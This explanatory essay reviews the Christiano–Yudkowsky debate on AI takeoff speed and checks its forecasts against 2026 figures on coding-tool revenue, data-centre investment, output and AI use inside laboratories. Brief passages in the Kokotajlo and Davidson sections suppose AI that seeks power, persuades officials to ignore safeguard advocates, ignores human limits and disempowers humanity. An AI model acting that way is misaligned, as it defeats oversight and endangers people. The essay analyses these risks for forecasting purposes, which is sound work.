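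Ajeya Cotra, another AI forecaster in the debate, doubted that regulation would hold back the industries that matter most. She thought large gains could come from hardware and software research, manufacturing and logistics, where companies mostly deal with each other and need fewer approvals than a hospital or a house builder. Christiano agreed that housing and healthcare are poor examples. He said that nobody expects explosive growth to begin there and that they have little effect on computer production.

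Yudkowsky partly accepted this. He said that if AI did much more of the work across the chip-making cycle, with no other bottlenecks, that would be a more important part of a rapid takeoff than he usually imagined. He still expected people to keep such systems from building houses.

Chip and data-centre construction also faces barriers. A company needs land, electricity and often local consent to build a data centre, and American voters have been reluctant to give that consent. Research on AI software needs less permission, because a company can start using a new model in its own laboratory the day it finishes training it.

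Christiano, who forecast a slow takeoff, conceded that a hard (fast) takeoff was very likely if people refused or were unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day became willing. His forecast therefore depends on laboratories using AI in their research as it becomes useful.

A simple model shows why. Suppose each year of progress at human speed lets AI take over another tenth of AI research. If AI does a share f of the work almost instantly and people do the rest, research goes

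1 / (1 − f)

times as fast. With half the work automated it goes twice as fast, and with 90% automated it goes ten times as fast. The next table compares laboratories that use AI throughout with laboratories that can't use it at all.

| Share of research AI could do | Speed if laboratories use it | Reached, if they use it throughout | Reached, if they don't use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | Year 1.8 | Year 2 |
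| 50% | 2 times | Year 3.8 | Year 5 |
| 80% | 5 times | Year 4.8 | Year 8 |
| 90% | 10 times | Year 5 | Year 9 |

Ending a ban would immediately speed up research, by a quarter if it ended in year 2 and to ten times the previous pace if it ended in year 9. The ban delays the fast period by about four years but removes the slower stages that would have come before it. Even without a ban, progress becomes very rapid at the end, with AI's share going from half to 90% in little more than a year. The model leaves out the chips needed for experiments, and including them would reduce the speed-up in both cases.

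An overhang in taxis can't cause a lasting acceleration in growth. If New York legalised driverless taxis tomorrow, many people would change how they travel, and some drivers would lose their jobs. But the taxi trade is well under 1% of the American economy, and extra taxis don't help design better ones, so growth would return to normal once the cars had arrived. AI used in AI research, by contrast, helps produce the next AI, which then does more research.

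The slow deployment of robotaxis is evidence about how long permission and setup take in ordinary industries. It is limited evidence about takeoff, because we can infer little from it about how quickly laboratories would adopt a system that helps their own researchers.

### Growth could arrive too late

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that economic output is a poor measure of the danger from AI, however quickly AI spreads. He thinks forecasters should care most about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce that danger. More capable AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but the two might need different abilities and different amounts of time. He compares predicting AI from growth figures to predicting fossil fuel use from global temperatures.

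In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, new technologies take several years to spread widely enough to affect output. An AI that wants power only has to neutralise the people trying to stop it, which takes less time. By the time robots and driverless cars have spread through the whole economy, much more advanced technology has arrived too, so annual growth jumps from 3% to 300% without a period at around 30%. Yet the takeoff is slow in the ways he cares about. Weaker AI has made a lot of money, many projects are competing, people are alarmed, and there have been smaller accidents to learn from.

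Conversely, a government might use most of a country's computers to build a single human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thinking. At that price it would replace few workers, so output would grow gradually enough to pass Christiano's test. But the AI might already be able to persuade officials to ignore people who wanted more safeguards.

Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonisation. By 1700, European powers ruled much of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world growth did not accelerate markedly until the nineteenth century. The figures for output in 1700 are rough reconstructions, and empires are a loose analogy for AI, but the example still shows that power can shift long before growth accelerates.

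He argues that the link between growth and the point of no return is too weak for growth to serve as a warning, though he doesn't claim that the point of no return must come first. He defines a slow takeoff by things like warning shots and the number of competing projects, which is closer to what people worry about. This definition is also harder to measure, as he admits, which makes forecasts based on it harder to score.

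In a 2023 analysis, Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, distinguished how fast AI's abilities improve around the human level (capability takeoff) from how fast its effect on the world grows (impact takeoff). He measured capability takeoff as the time between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could do all of them. He gave about a 25% chance that this would take less than a year, 50% less than three years, and 80% less than ten.

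If developers can make AI do what they intend, Davidson expects its impact to grow more slowly than its abilities. He guesses that going from AI actually doing 20% of economic tasks to more than 95% would take around ten years, because of ordinary deployment delays, opposition from workers and firms, and caution about handing over decisions. But laboratories might prefer to use their computing power for improving AI rather than for selling it. They could then release very advanced systems all at once, which would make the impact sudden.

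If developers fail to control AI, Davidson expects its impact to grow faster than its abilities, because the systems would stop respecting the limits people had set, including delays in deployment. He put about a 15% chance on AI adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy before some AI could disempower humanity. He called this number especially uncertain, but it is a useful middle position between Christiano, who expects AI to visibly transform the economy first, and Yudkowsky, who doesn't.

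### Five years after the debate

Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find predictions they disagreed on, because both expected fairly ordinary growth in the near future. Some of what they said in September 2021 can still be compared with what happened later.

Christiano thought it very likely that driverless cars would be in broad use before AI became dangerous. Yudkowsky expected the final approvals to come too late, though he allowed that ten years would be enough for many countries to approve them. Waymo now serves 15 cities, so regulators have allowed driverless cars into ordinary use before any AI catastrophe. But it provides half a million rides a week, only about 0.2% of Uber's worldwide rate of trips and deliveries in mid-2025, and most people still can't buy a car that drives without supervision. Christiano was right that some places would allow the cars, though, as Yudkowsky expected,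 a working car takes a long time to become a common one. Regulation is only partly to blame for the delay, because much of that time has gone into improving the cars and preparing cities.

#### Coding tools

Christiano's most precise forecast was about Codex, an OpenAI model that writes code. He guessed that its revenue would quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double annually. GitHub Copilot, the first big product built on Codex, went on general sale in June 2022, and Microsoft reported 400,000 subscribers within about a month. At $10 a month each, that is nearly $50 million a year if all of them paid.

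In February 2026, Anthropic put revenue from Claude Code at more than $2.5 billion a year. Christiano's forecast implied about $120 million for the whole technology by then, starting from $10 million in mid-2022 and doubling annually, so this one product was earning about twenty times as much. From Copilot's first month to February 2026, revenue doubled about every seven months, even without counting Claude Code's competitors.

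Christiano was right that coding tools would become valuable well before AI transformed the world, but he greatly underestimated how quickly this would happen. Yudkowsky had said that if he had to bet on a sudden jump in income, he would choose a lightly regulated field such as coding, which was a good choice. But he had also said that neither five years of stagnation nor a massive leap within two years would surprise him much, so he can't claim much credit for the result.

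#### Investment

In 2021 Christiano estimated that about $10 billion a year was spent on AI research and development, and about $100 billion on computer hardware research. He expected the total to reach trillions before takeoff. Yudkowsky said this sounded like something his model nearly ruled out, because it would require either huge profits or a widespread expectation of them. He later said that an observer should begin to lean slightly towards Christiano's view once spending on a particular project to build human-level AI passed $50 billion.

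Spending has since moved much closer to what Christiano expected. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former White House adviser, puts American investment in data centres and the computers and communications equipment inside them at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of the economy. He counts about half of this, 1.3% of the economy, as spending above the earlier trend. Plans for individual projects have also passed Yudkowsky's threshold. OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025 that they intended to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years.

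Exactly how much of this spending is for AI is hard to determine. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that the biggest cloud companies' investment figures include projects unrelated to AI, and that the companies increasingly lease data centres instead of building them. Investment also hasn't reached the level Christiano expected around takeoff, with 10 to 20% of the economy devoted to making and improving computer hardware and software.

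Christiano also guessed that an AI boom wouldn't raise steel production, and might lower it by diverting capacity into making computers. He was replying to Yudkowsky's remark that soaring prices for Tesla shares and Bitcoin had done little for steel output. Current figures fit Christiano's guess. Furman finds that construction of non-residential buildings other than data centres and power facilities has fallen by 13% in a year, with factories down 22%. Estevao (2026), in *AI Can Lift Global Growth*, likewise describes an American economy in which AI-intensive industries grow quickly while construction and manufacturing lag. Higher interest rates are one link between the AI boom and the fall in construction, but factory building had also been unusually high after large government subsidies, so part of the fall would probably have happened anyway.

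#### Output

Output has so far stayed close to its old path, as Yudkowsky expected. Furman estimates that data-centre building had raised American output by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. He used the Federal Reserve's large economic model to compare the actual economy with one where this investment had stayed on its 2015 to 2022 trend. His estimate is small mainly because he assumes that 75% of the extra spending goes on imports, which add to output in the countries that make the equipment rather than in America. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) also found that AI investment contributed much less to American growth in 2025 than the size of the boom suggests.

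Estevao, by contrast, writes that American output would have been markedly weaker without AI. The two may differ partly because they compare different things. AI spending can account for a large share of growth even if people and companies would have spent some of the money on other things without AI. Furman's method allows for this substitution because, in the model, higher interest rates discourage other investment.

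Christiano's test is about world output, so the imports should count too. The extra spending Furman describes comes to about $440 billion a year, or less than 0.4% of world output. Even if all of it were a net addition, it would have raised world growth by only about 0.2 percentage points a year since the boom began in mid-2024, while doubling output in four years would require growth to rise by about 16 points.

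Investment figures measure only spending on building AI. AI's lasting effect on output should come from higher productivity, which Furman's estimate leaves out. He sees signs of an improvement but calls them "debatable and not large". In an interview reported in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (Feng, 2026), he said that AI might have added about half a percentage point in total to American productivity growth since 2019. He expected annual productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5%, not to the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley imagine. The economist Ilian Mihov told Feng that he could find no AI miracle in the figures.

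Furman attributes the small effect mainly to how firms use AI, rather than to regulators. He thinks most firms have not yet used it on a large scale, some are losing productivity while they learn to use it, and perhaps a tenth have already made large gains. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, agree that most firms use AI lightly or not at all and that its effect on overall productivity looks small. They think the recent rise in productivity growth probably reflects causes that began before generative AI spread.

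So Yudkowsky's forecast for output has held up better than his reason for it. Christiano's theory is consistent with the same figures, because he never said the four-year doubling would begin by 2026. The two agreed on a clearer future sign. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe, and Yudkowsky said that such growth, if AI plainly caused it, would look much more like Christiano's picture. Yudkowsky sensibly wanted to exclude a rebound from a recession, since its growth rate is measured against a year of reduced output.

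### Inside the laboratories

AI companies face few of the barriers that slow adoption elsewhere, because they already own the computers and their staff know the technology. If AI spread slowly even within these companies, regulation could hardly be the reason.

Capable AI has spread very quickly within Anthropic. Its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing that Infobae reported in October. Daily code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. In a September post, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

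The volume of code exaggerates the gain, as it did in the study of developers using coding agents. The 26% figure is a better measure of research, but it comes from a company describing its own product and relies on ratings by that company's models. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go 1.35 times as fast. The true speedup could be lower, because people still supervise Claude's share, or higher, because Claude also helps with work that people lead.

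These figures support Christiano's most important assumption. Laboratories are using AI for research that it can still only partly do, so they are not building up the kind of overhang he feared. But the rise from under 1% to 26% took only six months, so a process that passes through every intermediate stage can still leave governments very little time to respond to each one.

Other evidence favours Yudkowsky. Christiano did not expect that, before a four-year doubling of world output, there would be giant projects in which Google automated its own work without large effects on the outside economy. Anthropic has automated some of its own work while world output grows at its usual pace. The match is imperfect, because AI companies now earn far more from outside customers than they did in 2021, and people still lead most of Anthropic's research. But Christiano also said that a large gap between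 what AI looks able to do and what it does in the economy would be evidence for Yudkowsky's view, and rapid progress inside laboratories could widen that gap.

Davidson's distinction accounts for this combination fairly well. He expected AI to affect AI research almost as soon as it could help, and the rest of the economy several years later. If he is right, the first signs of a takeoff will appear in how laboratories divide work between people and machines, long before they appear in economic output. Laboratories can also measure their own research every month, whereas statisticians could confirm a four-year doubling of output only after most of the four years had passed.

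Christiano's concession also matters for any agreement to keep AI out of AI research. Such a rule could allow more time for safety work, but if AI kept improving by other means, the overhang would grow while the rule lasted. Lifting the rule in stages, with a limit on how much research AI could do at each stage, would restore some of the intermediate steps that a sudden repeal would skip.
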